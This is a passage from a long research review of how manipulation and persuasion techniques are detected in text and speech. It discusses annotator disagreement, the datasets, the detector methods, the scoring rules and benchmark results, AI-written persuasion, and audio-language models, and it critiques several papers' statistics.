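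This approach makes sense when the guidelines determine the correct label. An annotator who marks the proverb about the pig as name calling has broken a rule, and feedback should help. The approach is less convincing when the expert has no better evidence than the annotators. If an expert declared that "works for Moscow" is an appeal to fear, everyone could learn to label it that way, but this would not show that the people who disagreed had misread it.

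Others see disagreement as a real difference in judgement. Gao and colleagues argue that annotators can be sure of their answers even when they disagree. They asked each annotator to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then calculated the majority side's share of the total confidence for each dialogue. The median share was 1.00 and the mean was 0.87, which they present as evidence of confident agreement.

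The median is weak evidence because two-thirds of the dialogues were unanimous, and a unanimous dialogue scores 1.00 even if everyone was guessing. The mean is more informative. If all the annotators had been equally confident, each split dialogue would have scored 2/3, and the mean would have been 0.67 + 0.33 × 2/3 ≈ 0.89. The actual mean is slightly lower, so the lone dissenters must have been, on average, at least as confident as the two people who outvoted them. That doesn't look like carelessness, but it isn't conclusive, because an annotator who rated their confidence 5 every time and often disagreed with the others would have the same effect.

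The definition probably causes some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues gave their annotators the one from MentalManip, which defines manipulation as using language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. It doesn't mention hidden influence, pressure or weaknesses in judgement. Taken literally, it covers the boiler seller's pitch with honest figures, which is meant to change the family's view of the plan and earn him a sale. An annotator who applied the definition literally would flag far more dialogues than one who relied on the everyday meaning, and both would be following the instructions reasonably.

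Annotators may also disagree because they lack information. Those who worked on MultiManip found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigning innocence. Anger is usually apparent from the words. A denial is manipulative only if the speaker did what he is denying, and the transcript may not show whether he did. Two annotators who guess differently about the facts may have the same idea of manipulation, and neither has necessarily made a mistake.

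Disagreements about techniques with clear rules are therefore more likely to come from error than disagreements about whether someone is being manipulative. Researchers could test this by giving annotators the same texts again a few weeks later. Careless annotators would often change their answers, while those with a different standard would mostly repeat them.

The usual ways of settling disagreements discard this information. A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was, and a label settled by group discussion may not show that anyone objected. Some researchers keep only the unanimous cases, which removes 27 per cent of MentalManip and 33 per cent of ReaMent. The remaining dialogues are presumably easier, so a detector that does well on them may still do badly on the cases that people find hard. Publishing every annotator's answer alongside the final label would let others decide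 how to treat the disputed cases.

### What the datasets lack

None of the conversation datasets contains ordinary private conversations. Scriptwriters make manipulation clear enough for an audience to follow, and *Survivor* contestants are competing for a prize in front of cameras. Even ReaMent's conversations come from videos that ended up online. A couple's text messages would be more realistic, but both partners would have to agree to share them, and a manipulative partner has good reason to refuse.

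The annotators also had to guess what speakers intended. Khanna and colleagues' annotators judged only the dialogue, although *Survivor* contestants regularly explain their plans to the camera in separate interviews. Researchers could get better evidence of intent by comparing those interviews with what the contestants told one another.

The labels don't record whether the attempt worked, either. MentalManip's annotators marked whether a dialogue had a victim, but this was another judgement about fictional characters. Change My View partly solves this problem, because people there can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind. Linking those awards to SafePersuasion's labels could show whether comments labelled manipulative were more persuasive, although people may not always know, or admit, what changed their minds.

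The datasets also lack examples of manipulation by omission, which leaves no words to label. Court transcripts might be a good place to start collecting examples, because the opposing side has good reason to point out what a speaker has left out.

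## How do text detectors work, and how accurate are they?

The driving-charge leaflet from the second section begins, "Councillor Reed and her anti-car zealots want £6 from you every time you drive into town." Researchers have built three main kinds of detector that could check this sentence for manipulative techniques.

### One sentence, three methods

The simplest detectors add up weights for small pieces of text. Piskorski and colleagues built one for their 2026 corpus that uses runs of three to five characters, so "zealots" becomes "zea", "zeal", "alots" and so on. During training, each run gets a weight for each technique, based on which examples it appeared in. If "zeal" has a weight of 0.9 for name calling, "alots" has 0.6, and the rest of the sentence adds up to -1.1, the total is 0.4. Because this is above zero, the classifier labels the sentence as name calling. It would probably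 give the same label to "There were no zealots at the meeting", since it doesn't account for how "no" affects the rest of the sentence.

The second kind is a transformer, a neural network that represents each word in the context of the words around it. Developers first train it on ordinary text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples. To find spans, it gives each word one of three tags: B for the beginning of a span, I for the inside and O for everything outside. Here "anti-car" should get a B, "zealots" an I and the other words an O. A second model then uses the marked words and their sentence to give each technique a probability, perhaps 0.7 for name calling and 0.2 for loaded language. It can't label a span that the first model missed.

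The third kind of detector is a language model prompted to identify the techniques in a text. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave models a news article and asked which of 14 techniques it contained. In a second version of the prompt, they also asked for an explanation of each choice. For the leaflet, the output might be, "Name calling: 'anti-car zealots' insults the people who support the charge." Prompting without labelled examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a few is called few-shot. This method needs little or no training data, but the model may apply the label "name calling" differently from the annotators.

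### Credit for a partial match

In 2019, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues set out a scoring rule that gives a detector partial credit for marking part of a span, such as "zealots" when annotators marked "anti-car zealots". Later competitions adapted the rule. Precision is the average fraction of each detected span's characters that fall inside an annotated span with the same label. Recall is the average fraction of each annotated span that the detector covered.

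Suppose the only true span in the leaflet's first sentence is "anti-car zealots", which has 16 characters and the label "name calling".

| What the detector marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zealots" as name calling, and "every time you drive into town" as exaggeration | (7/7 + 0/30) / 2 = 0.50 | 7/16 ≈ 0.44 | 0.47 |
| The whole sentence as name calling | 16/89 ≈ 0.18 | 16/16 = 1 | 0.30 |
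| "anti-car zealots" as loaded language | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is harsh, because human annotators often confuse those two labels. Marking "every time you drive into town" halves the first detector's precision, even though that phrase may be misleading.

In the 2020 competition on English news, the best team scored about 0.52 for finding spans that contained a technique, without having to name it. The best score for naming the technique in spans the organisers had already marked was 0.62.

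### Finding techniques and naming them

More recent competitions have often used whole paragraphs, which avoids partial matches. In the 2025 Slavic competition, teams first had to say whether a paragraph contained any of 25 techniques, and then which ones. The yes-or-no scores are high, but they need to be compared with the score of a detector that flags every paragraph. If a share p of the paragraphs contain a technique, that detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

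| Language | Paragraphs with a technique | F1 for flagging everything | Best F1, yes or no | Best macro-F1, naming techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 54% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 46% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 63% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Russian | 75% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Slovene | 32% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The best detector for Russian text was barely better than flagging every paragraph, and some entries did worse than that. *Fine-Tuned Transformer-Based Weighted Soft Voting Ensemble for Persuasion Technique Classification* (Yahan, Sarker and Islam) averaged the probabilities from several fine-tuned transformers and scored 0.804 on the Russian paragraphs. The Slovene result is more impressive, although the score is slightly lower. The Croatian score comes from only 74 paragraphs.

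Naming the techniques was much harder. One team had the best macro-F1 in four of the five languages by prompting two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, but it came last on the yes-or-no task in four languages and second-last in the fifth. Fine-tuning probably teaches a model how much loaded wording annotators tolerate before they mark a paragraph. A prompted model hasn't been trained on those judgments, but it can use what it learned earlier about techniques such as the straw man, even if the task's training data contain only a few examples.

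Fine-tuned models often fail to detect techniques that are rare in their training data. Piskorski and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer for each language in the 2026 corpus and tested it on single sentences. The Bulgarian model scored 0.68 on name calling, which had 233 training examples, and zero on guilt by association, which had 24. The Polish model scored 0.61 on appeals to authority but zero on at least nine other techniques, including straw man and false dilemma. The Russian model, which had about half as much training data as either of the others, scored zero on most techniques. Some of these zeros mean little because the test sets contained only a handful of examples, such as a single appeal to time in the Bulgarian set.

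The researchers also asked five language models which of the six broad groups of techniques each sentence belonged to. Even on this simpler task, which needed no training examples, micro-F1 was only 0.25 to 0.40. When asked about one group at a time, the models did best on attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, which are often visible in a single phrase. They had more trouble with distraction, and a single sentence seldom shows what the speaker is distracting people from.

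A model trained in the usual way can make few mistakes on a rare technique by never predicting it. *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that counters this by penalizing misses more heavily. During training, an error on a technique that is present gets a weight of β, and an error on one that is absent gets 1 − β. If β were 0.8, a miss would count four times as much as an equally bad false alarm. In an earlier version of the paper, *Spotting Persuasion* (2025), this change raised macro-F1 on English news from 0.13 to 0.22 and micro-F1 from 0.34 to 0.41. The model has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), but it slightly outperformed one with 355 million. The researchers trained it on French articles machine-translated into English, because the French articles contained all 23 techniques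 and the English ones only 19.

Creanga and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with prompted ones on the news articles from the 2020 competition. The fine-tuned models were masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, and the prompted ones were causal language models, the kind behind chatbots. The best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa V3 Large, had an F1 of 0.632, almost the same as the 0.636 of the best prompted model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini found 78 per cent of the techniques, but only 54 per cent of the techniques it reported were correct.

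Both scores come from an easier task than the 0.62 from 2020, although the paper presents them as improvements on it. The 2020 teams had to name the technique in each marked span, whereas these models only had to list the techniques that occurred somewhere in an article. The articles contain about 17 marked spans each, and loaded language is the most common technique, so a model can score well on it by listing it for nearly every article. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.94 on loaded language and only 0.18 on bandwagon.

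Asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for explanations raised its recall from 0.71 to 0.95 but lowered its precision from 0.54 to 0.37, perhaps because some justification can be found for almost any label. Newer models generally did better. Google's scores rose from 0.37 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.46 for 1.5 Pro and 0.64 for 2.5 Flash. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do. Better models should help most with techniques that require following a long argument, such as the straw man.

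### Methods for conversations

Manipulation between two people often depends on what each of them wants. Suppose Tom says he wants to see his friends on Friday, and Anna sighs and says, "Fine. I'll sit here on my own again." None of her words is hostile, so a detector that looked only for harsh language would miss the guilt trip.

In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had a language model read a whole conversation and summarise what each speaker intends, one speaker at a time. It might write that Tom wants an evening out and that Anna wants him to feel guilty enough to stay at home. The model then gets the conversation again with both summaries and decides whether it contains manipulation. Ma and colleagues checked the summaries for 50 manipulative film dialogues and found that 82 per cent pointed to the right manipulator.

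*MENTALMAC* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training small models. It uses Llama3-70B as the teacher and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the student.

1. The teacher combines pairs of dialogues that have the same label into new dialogues, which gives the student more to learn from.
2. For each dialogue, the teacher writes a correct explanation of the label, an incorrect one, and feedback on what is wrong with the incorrect one.
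3. The student first learns to write the feedback. It then also learns to judge dialogues and give reasons, and finally to answer just yes or no.

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on a large model's output. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks and began with the yes-or-no answers, the student's accuracy was 0.650 instead of 0.758.

Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, focused on finding where manipulation occurs in a conversation. A reasoning model read each conversation ten times and picked out the manipulative lines, and another model summarised the ten answers. The researchers then trained a small Llama model to find those lines before training it to judge whole conversations.

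All three groups tested their methods on the film dialogues in MentalManip that the annotators had labelled unanimously. About 69 per cent of these are manipulative, so a detector that labelled every dialogue manipulative would have an accuracy of about 0.69. Some models come close to this. Given no examples, Llama-3.1-8B detected 99.3 per cent of the manipulative dialogues and had an accuracy of 0.695. The table below therefore also gives specificity, calculated from the published figures.

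| Method and model | Compared with | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-aware prompting, GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 0.677 → 0.726 | 0.691 → 0.785 | 0.65 → 0.59 |
| MentalMAC, Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B without the training | 0.624 → 0.758 | 0.618 → 0.925 | 0.64 → 0.38 |
| Training on marked lines, Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-13B with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.768 → 0.826 | 0.835 → 0.890 | 0.62 → 0.66 |

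Much of the accuracy gain from intent-aware prompting and MentalMAC came from flagging more dialogues as manipulative, which raises accuracy when most of the test dialogues are manipulative. After MentalMAC training, the student model flagged about six in ten of the non-manipulative dialogues. The average of recall and specificity, which a detector can't raise just by flagging everything, rose by only about 2 points for intent-aware prompting and 3 for MentalMAC, compared with about 5 for training on marked lines. The last comparison is less direct because the baseline is a different model from an earlier paper, and the published figures imply that the test dialogues weren't exactly the same.

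Intent-aware prompting also seems to need a capable model. When Gao and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-3B without further training, accuracy fell from 0.624 to 0.461, and the model missed nearly three-quarters of the manipulative dialogues. A small model may write poor summaries and then rely on them.

MentalMAC also raised accuracy on ReaMent, the dataset of conversations from web videos, from 0.578 to 0.713. But this result is hard to interpret, because the researchers had used a similar model, also trained with MentalMAC, to choose 9,401 candidate dialogues for ReaMent out of 102,323. Manipulative dialogues that the earlier model missed never entered the dataset, which makes MentalMAC's recall look better. The non-manipulative dialogues in ReaMent are all ones that the earlier model wrongly flagged, which makes MentalMAC's specificity look worse.

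SELF-PERCEPT, the method that Khanna and colleagues designed for groups, first has a language model list what each person says and does, including any mismatch between the two. For Anna, it could note that she agreed to Tom's plan but sighed and brought up being alone. The model then uses this list to infer what each person really thinks and to name any manipulative technique. The first step works less well on a transcript that leaves out cues like the sigh.

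On the 220 *Survivor* dialogues, GPT-4o named manipulation techniques with an accuracy of 0.42 using SELF-PERCEPT, 0.39 using few-shot prompting, and 0.34 using chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering. SELF-PERCEPT's lead over few-shot prompting is about seven dialogues. On MentalManip, accuracy was 0.45 with SELF-PERCEPT and 0.35 with chain-of-thought prompting. With Llama-3.1-8B on the *Survivor* dialogues, SELF-PERCEPT was only 2 points ahead of chain-of-thought prompting.

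The paper also reports F1 gains of 3 to 4 points over chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-4o, but something is wrong with these figures. For the *Survivor* dialogues, it gives a precision of 0.31, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.37. If F1 is averaged over techniques in the same way as precision and recall, it can't be higher than their mean, about 0.26. The accuracy figures are therefore more reliable, and they suggest that even the better methods misidentify the techniques more than half the time.

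### Manipulative campaign or private opinion?

Deciding whether a text is manipulative is harder in politics, because an angry voter and a paid propagandist can write the same sentence. In *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) tried to separate manipulative stories from legitimate criticism in about 1.26 million posts from X, Reddit and Telegram. Most of the posts were in German, and they mainly concerned politicians and parties around the time of Germany's 2025 election.

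Researchers gave the model Qwen3.5-122B a description of known influence campaigns, such as a Russian operation that cloned news sites, and examples of ordinary criticism. The prompt instructed it not to flag scepticism about policy, criticism of the government or complaints about money. Software then grouped the flagged posts by similarity, and a larger model summarised each group. This produced 41 narratives, the largest of which was the accusation that the German government was deliberately endangering children by letting in violent migrants.

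To check the first step, one person judged 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts without knowing which were which. The model's precision was 0.66 and its recall 0.92. Recall on the full collection must be lower, because only about a tenth of its posts were flagged, compared with half of the sample. The figures imply that 66 of the 100 flagged posts and about 6 of the 100 unflagged ones were manipulative. At those rates, 1,000 posts from the full collection would include 66 manipulative posts among the 100 flagged and about 54 among the 900 unflagged, giving a recall of about 66/120, or 0.55. These estimates also leave out posts that the judge found too ambiguous to classify, which the researchers replaced with others.

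One of the false alarms was a post whose author promised to vote for a politician only if "#Remigration" was in the party's programme. The model linked the slogan to campaigns that present migration as a threat to people's identity, but the human judge thought the post could be one citizen's sincere opinion. The judge found the model's explanations sound for 95.5 per cent of the posts but disagreed with its labels for 20 per cent, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a label is correct.

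The prompt defined the target as intentional, coordinated behaviour, but readers can't tell from a single post whether anyone coordinated it. Schneider and colleagues argue that grouping the posts afterwards removes many false alarms, because stray opinions don't form large groups. This should work for unusual opinions, but thousands of sincere voters can share a popular complaint. Evidence about the accounts, such as whether many of them posted the same text within minutes, would probably help more than a better reading of the words. In one case the model did use evidence from outside the text, when it identified a web address as belonging to the Russian state broadcaster RT although the prompt hadn't mentioned that address.

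### Persuasion written by AI

Detectors are trained mostly on human writing, but language models produce a growing amount of persuasive text. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text is harder to detect. They built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

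The researchers started with human texts that annotators had labelled persuasive or not persuasive. The English texts came from news articles, posts by diplomats and government bodies, and the Reddit forum Change My View, while those in other languages came only from news. Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then produced four new versions of each persuasive text. Three were rewrites of the original, and the fourth was a persuasive text based only on a short factual summary. Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts, and both accepted 88 per cent as persuasive, true to the facts and in line with the instructions.

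The same four models then served as detectors, without being given any examples. This table gives the F1 scores of two of them on English news, with an invented example of each version.

| Version | Example | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | "Councillor Reed and her anti-car zealots want £6 from you." | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase | "Councillor Reed and her car-hating fanatics are after £6 of your money." | 0.70 | 0.75 |
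| Subtler | "Residents might ask whether Councillor Reed's £6 charge reflects a particular view of motorists." | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Stronger | "Councillor Reed and her most ruthless anti-car zealots want even more of your money." | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Written from a summary | "Don't let the council empty your pockets. Say no to the £6 charge today!" | 0.90 | 0.81 |

In English, F1 was on average 10 per cent higher for texts written from a summary than for human-written texts, 5 per cent higher for strengthened texts, and 20 per cent lower for subtler texts. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. In German, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.94 on texts written from a summary and 0.44 on subtler ones.

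Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that a model overdoes the obvious signs of persuasion when simply asked to persuade. Their comparison of 196 features of grammar and vocabulary supports this. Strengthened texts contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "more" and "best", and most of the models used more commands when they wrote from a summary. The subtler texts used "might" and plain statements more often. A reader would use roughly the same cues to tell an advertisement from a report.

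Another explanation, that the detectors were reacting to AI writing in general, is unlikely because the AI-written paraphrases were no easier to detect than the originals. In principle, a detector could have done well by flagging anything that sounded like a chatbot, since all the non-persuasive texts were written by people. The AI texts also had more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the human ones.

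The low scores for subtler texts are harder to interpret. The persuasion may be just as strong but better hidden, or the rewriting may have removed some of it. The annotators' check makes it unlikely that the rewriting removed all of it, but the researchers didn't measure whether either version changed anyone's mind. If the subtler leaflet persuades nobody, missing it does little harm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* points out that most tests of manipulation and persuasion aren't linked to measured effects on people.

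The four detectors scored poorly on Change My View, even on human writing. Their F1 scores on the human texts were between 0.62 and 0.67, while flagging every text would have scored 0.67, because half of the texts in each test were persuasive. Commenters on the forum write to change someone's mind, so a detector that looks for attempts to persuade will find them in both the persuasive and the unpersuasive half.

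### Arguments, new genres and missing labels

The low specificities for film dialogues suggest that detectors often mistake ordinary conflict for manipulation. Gao and colleagues say that language models confuse manipulation with persuasion and arguments. It is hard to tell how many of these mistakes are due to rudeness, because the published scores don't separate polite dialogues from hostile ones. Detectors may rely on rudeness because insults are easy to recognise and manipulative film characters often use them. A detector that did so would flag a couple's honest shouting match about the washing-up and miss Anna's quiet remark about being on her own. Wang and colleagues, who created MentalManip, found that training models on existing datasets of toxic language did not solve the problem.

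Detectors can also fail when the kind of text changes. Meguellati and colleagues trained their small model on news and tested it on sentences from Facebook advertisements for Australia's 2022 federal election. Its accuracy at separating persuasive from neutral sentences was 59 per cent. About 56 per cent of the sentences were persuasive, so always answering "persuasive" would have done nearly as well. When they trained the same kind of model on 493 sentences from the advertisements, its accuracy on the other 165 was 82 per cent.

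This gap may come from differences in labelling as well as the change of genre. The researchers labelled the advertisements with a different scheme, before the 23-technique news dataset came out, and later reduced both sets of labels to "persuasive" and "neutral". A model trained on the news labels may therefore have been applying a different standard. Either way, a few hundred local examples made a large difference, which is encouraging for anyone able to label that many.

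MentalMAC seemed to handle a change of material better. A model trained on ReaMent's web videos had an accuracy of 0.740 on MentalManip's film dialogues, compared with 0.758 for one trained on the film dialogues themselves. However, most dialogues in both datasets are manipulative, so a model that tends to label dialogues manipulative will do reasonably well on either. Neither test shows how MentalMAC would perform on ordinary family conversations.

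Some errors come from the list of labels itself. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 23 techniques in the news dataset with a list of 48 strategies found in false or misleading claims. Twenty of the 23 have at least a partial counterpart among the 48, but the news list has large gaps, with no label for cherry-picking, missing context, misleading statistics or false attribution. Suppose the leaflet said that trade had fallen by 12 per cent in a town with a similar charge, and the writer had picked the one bad month out of twenty-four. A detector trained on the 23 techniques might flag the sentence as causal oversimplification, but it would have no label for cherry-picking the month.

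## Can manipulation be detected in speech?

A detector with a recording of Anna saying "Fine. I'll sit here on my own again" could use her sigh, tone and any pause before she spoke. Detecting manipulation is different from detecting a synthetic voice, because people can manipulate in their own voices and software can read out an honest message.

### Three designs

Suppose the boiler seller pauses for a second midway through his line about January. Researchers could pass the line to a detector in three ways.

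| Design | What the detector receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the speech and judge the words | "Picture them in January with no heating" | The whole delivery, and any words the software mishears |
| Write the delivery into the transcript | "Picture them in January [1.0-second pause] with no heating [quieter, pitch falls]" | Anything nobody chose to measure, such as a sigh |
| Give the sound to an audio-language model | The recording | Possibly nothing, but the model may not use the delivery, and its reasons are hard to check |

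The first design works with any of the text detectors from the previous section, including the strongest language models. The second is easy to inspect, because anyone can read what the detector received. Only the third could pick up cues that nobody thought to measure.

A recording contains words as well as tone, so an audio-language model (one that takes sound as well as text) could detect manipulation from the words alone. To find out what the tone adds, researchers need to test the same model on the transcript, the recording and both together.

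### Film dialogue in synthetic voices

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried the third design in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*. They built a test set, SpeechMentalManip, from film dialogues that MentalManip's annotators had labelled unanimously. Text-to-speech software read the dialogues in six voices, with each character keeping the same voice throughout. The researchers then gave an audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, four labelled examples, asked it five times whether each clip was manipulative, and took the majority answer.

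| Original label | Model: manipulative | Model: not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 87 | 163 | 250 |
| Not manipulative | 16 | 74 | 90 |

The model's recall was 87/250 = 0.348, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the manipulative clips. Its specificity was 74/90 = 0.822 and its precision was 87/103 = 0.845. The precision was high partly because most of the clips were manipulative, and flagging every clip would have given 0.735. With equal numbers of manipulative and non-manipulative clips, the same recall and specificity would have given a precision of 0.348/(0.348 + 0.178) ≈ 0.66.

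When the model flagged a clip, it also named a technique. It chose intimidation for 49 per cent of the manipulative clips it caught, and persuasion or seduction for another 30 per cent. It also gave one of those two labels to 15 of its 16 false alarms. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was responding to stern or warm voices and missing techniques that depend on meaning, such as making excuses.

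That explanation fits intimidation better than seduction. Intimidation makes up only 14 per cent of the technique labels in the written dialogues the clips came from. Persuasion or seduction makes up 26 per cent, so the model chose that label about as often as one would expect. The words could also explain some of the mistakes. One false alarm for seduction was based on the line "I'm in love with you. How do you like that?", which a reader might have flagged too.

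Eight student volunteers then judged 100 of the dialogues as text and as audio. Half of the dialogues had originally been labelled manipulative.

| Original label | Readers: manipulative | Readers: not | Listeners: manipulative | Listeners: not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 31 | 19 | 28 | 22 |
| Not manipulative | 9 | 41 | 22 | 28 |

Readers matched the original label for 72 dialogues and listeners for 56. Since half of the original labels were "manipulative", the agreement expected by chance is 0.50 in both cases:

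- Readers: kappa = (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44
- Listeners: kappa = (0.56 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.12

With only 100 dialogues, 56 matches is not clearly better than tossing a coin.

Chen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is harder for both people and models to detect in speech than in text. Listeners missed only slightly more manipulative dialogues than readers did (22 against 19), but they suspected manipulation in many more of the other dialogues (22 against 9). The model, by contrast, mainly erred by labelling too few dialogues as manipulative.

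It is also unclear whether listeners agreed with one another less than readers did. Among the four most consistent annotators for each format, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for text and 0.42 for audio, but Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.51 for both. Some listeners may therefore have agreed fairly well about something that the original labels didn't capture.

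### Was the sound to blame?

The low recall may have little to do with sound. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni's results with other models' published text scores, such as GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy of 0.724, but didn't test Qwen2.5-Omni itself on the transcripts. An unsuitable prompt can lower recall just as much, as intent-aware prompting did for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on written dialogues.

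The choice of model also affected the result. Chen and colleagues scored only Qwen2.5-Omni. They tried at least two other models, SALMONN and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these often called harmless clips manipulative, for instance when a voice sounded agitated. They chose Qwen2.5-Omni partly because it didn't have this bias. The paper's claim that "models" have high specificity on speech is therefore based on one model, selected in a way that favored that result. A full test of Gemini might well have found low specificity.

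The labels are another problem, since they came from people who had read the dialogues. If a line looks like a threat on the page but sounds like a joke, a listener who hears the joke gets marked wrong. That makes it hard to say whether the listeners' 44 mismatches were mistakes.

SpeechMentalManip also can't be used to test strategic silence. Listeners judge people by how long they pause before answering, as an earlier section described, but the software put exactly 0.2 seconds between turns, so a guilty character answers an accusation as quickly as an innocent one. The researchers also evened out the loudness of the lines. Because the software voiced each line separately, nobody interrupts or talks over anyone else.

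The synthetic voices may not have conveyed the manipulation. The six voices included "Grandpa Spuds Oxley" and "Grandma Muffin", which may not have been convincing as manipulative film characters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that poorly performed manipulation might lose its force. They used synthetic speech because the film scripts had no matching audio and copyright would have prevented them from sharing the original clips.

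### Hearing hesitation without acting on it

An audio model may recognise a tone of voice but fail to use it. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and an older model, Qwen2-Audio, as assistants that help a simulated user choose something such as a flight. Each of the 480 scenarios has 11 options, and the user has three needs that they don't mention at first. If the assistant suggests a night flight to someone who prefers to travel by day, the user might say only "That could work…" in a hesitant synthetic voice. A good assistant would ask another question before settling on that flight.

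| What the assistant received | Chose the best option (average of two models) |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Recording | 15.9% |
| Transcript and recording | 15.1% |
| Transcript and an emotion label from separate software | 29.0% or 32.5%, depending on the software |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgement, from the recording, of whether the user was satisfied | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct answer to that question | 40.5% |

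Adding the recording to the transcript made almost no difference. But when the researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni directly whether a reply sounded settled or unsettled, it was right 85 per cent of the time with one speech synthesiser and 76 per cent with another. People were right 92 per cent of the time with both. The model could often detect the difference from the sound, but it didn't use this information to choose what to do next until it had put its judgement into words.

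Part of the improvement may come simply from asking the model to consider whether the user is satisfied, which might help even if it has only the transcript. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. A side experiment with five text models suggests that the effect could be large. In 48 scenarios, telling the models after every reply that the user was still unsatisfied raised success from 34.8 to 53.3 per cent, and accurate labels raised it to 68.1 per cent. A label with no information about the user's voice therefore produced more than half of the gain seen with accurate labels.

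Adding the recording also didn't help when users stated their preferences in words. In those cases, the assistants succeeded 52.3 per cent of the time with the transcript alone and 49.8 per cent with both the transcript and the recording.

A manipulation detector could work in the same two steps, first writing down how each line sounds and whether the tone fits the words, then judging the conversation. For Anna, it might write, "She agrees, but sounds hurt." This design is inferred from a test about flights and other services, not manipulation. The synthetic users were also meant to sound hesitant, whereas someone manipulating a partner may try to sound sincere.

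### Writing pauses into the prompt

If describing the sound in words helps, the form of the description might matter. Uehara (2026) tested this for pauses in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*. A DeepSeek language model rated how fluently 130 learners of English spoke in a role-play about a part-time job. About 80 trained people had already rated each recording. The model received the same words each time, with the pauses described in one of three ways.

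| How the prompt described the pauses | Correlation with the human ratings |
|---|---|
| Overall figures, such as the share of time spent silent | 0.774 |
| The length of each pause, written where it occurred | 0.705 |
| The same, with advice to give more weight to pauses in mid-clause and before rare words | 0.687 |

None of the differences was statistically reliable, though with 130 recordings the test could have missed a small one. A simple formula based on five measurements, mostly of timing, did about as well (0.764) without a language model. Uehara argues that counting and adding up pauses is arithmetic, which ordinary software does exactly and a language model only approximates. All three prompts included the pauses, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pauses add to the words alone.

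The result may not carry over to manipulation. Fluency depends largely on how much someone pauses overall, so totals capture most of the relevant information. The boiler seller's pause before "with no heating" would hardly change his average, and a detector that received only averages would miss it. The position of a pause should matter more for strategic silence than it did for fluency, but this experiment can't confirm that.

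Giving the model the audio doesn't easily solve the problem. Uehara cites a study in which Qwen2-Audio, without special training, rated fluency directly from recordings, and its scores had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.05).

### Fallacies in recorded debates

Political debates provide real speech, and so far audio has added little to the transcripts. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to find fallacies in American presidential debates. Teams could use transcripts, recordings or both. They trained their systems on older debates, and the organisers tested the systems on Donald Trump's 2024 debates against Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. One task was to decide whether a sentence contained a fallacy, and the other was to identify which of six types it was,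 such as appeal to emotion, slogan or slippery slope.

| Task | Best F1 from words | Best F1 from sound | Best F1 from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fallacy? | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Which fallacy is it? (macro-F1) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Only 229 of the 2,175 test sentences contained a fallacy, so flagging every sentence would have scored 0.19 on the first task. The best system that used only sound barely improved on that. Nine entries, including the organisers' baselines, were scored both with words alone and with words and sound. Adding sound improved only one of them, by less than 0.01.

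The way these systems combined words and sound may be partly responsible. *Leveraging Context for Multimodal Fallacy Classification in Political Debates* (Pittiglio, 2025) describes an entry that trained one model on text and another on audio, then merged their outputs, so neither model could learn that a phrase means something different in a particular tone. Pittiglio also had to cut recordings off at 15 seconds to save memory, which shortened 17 per cent of them.

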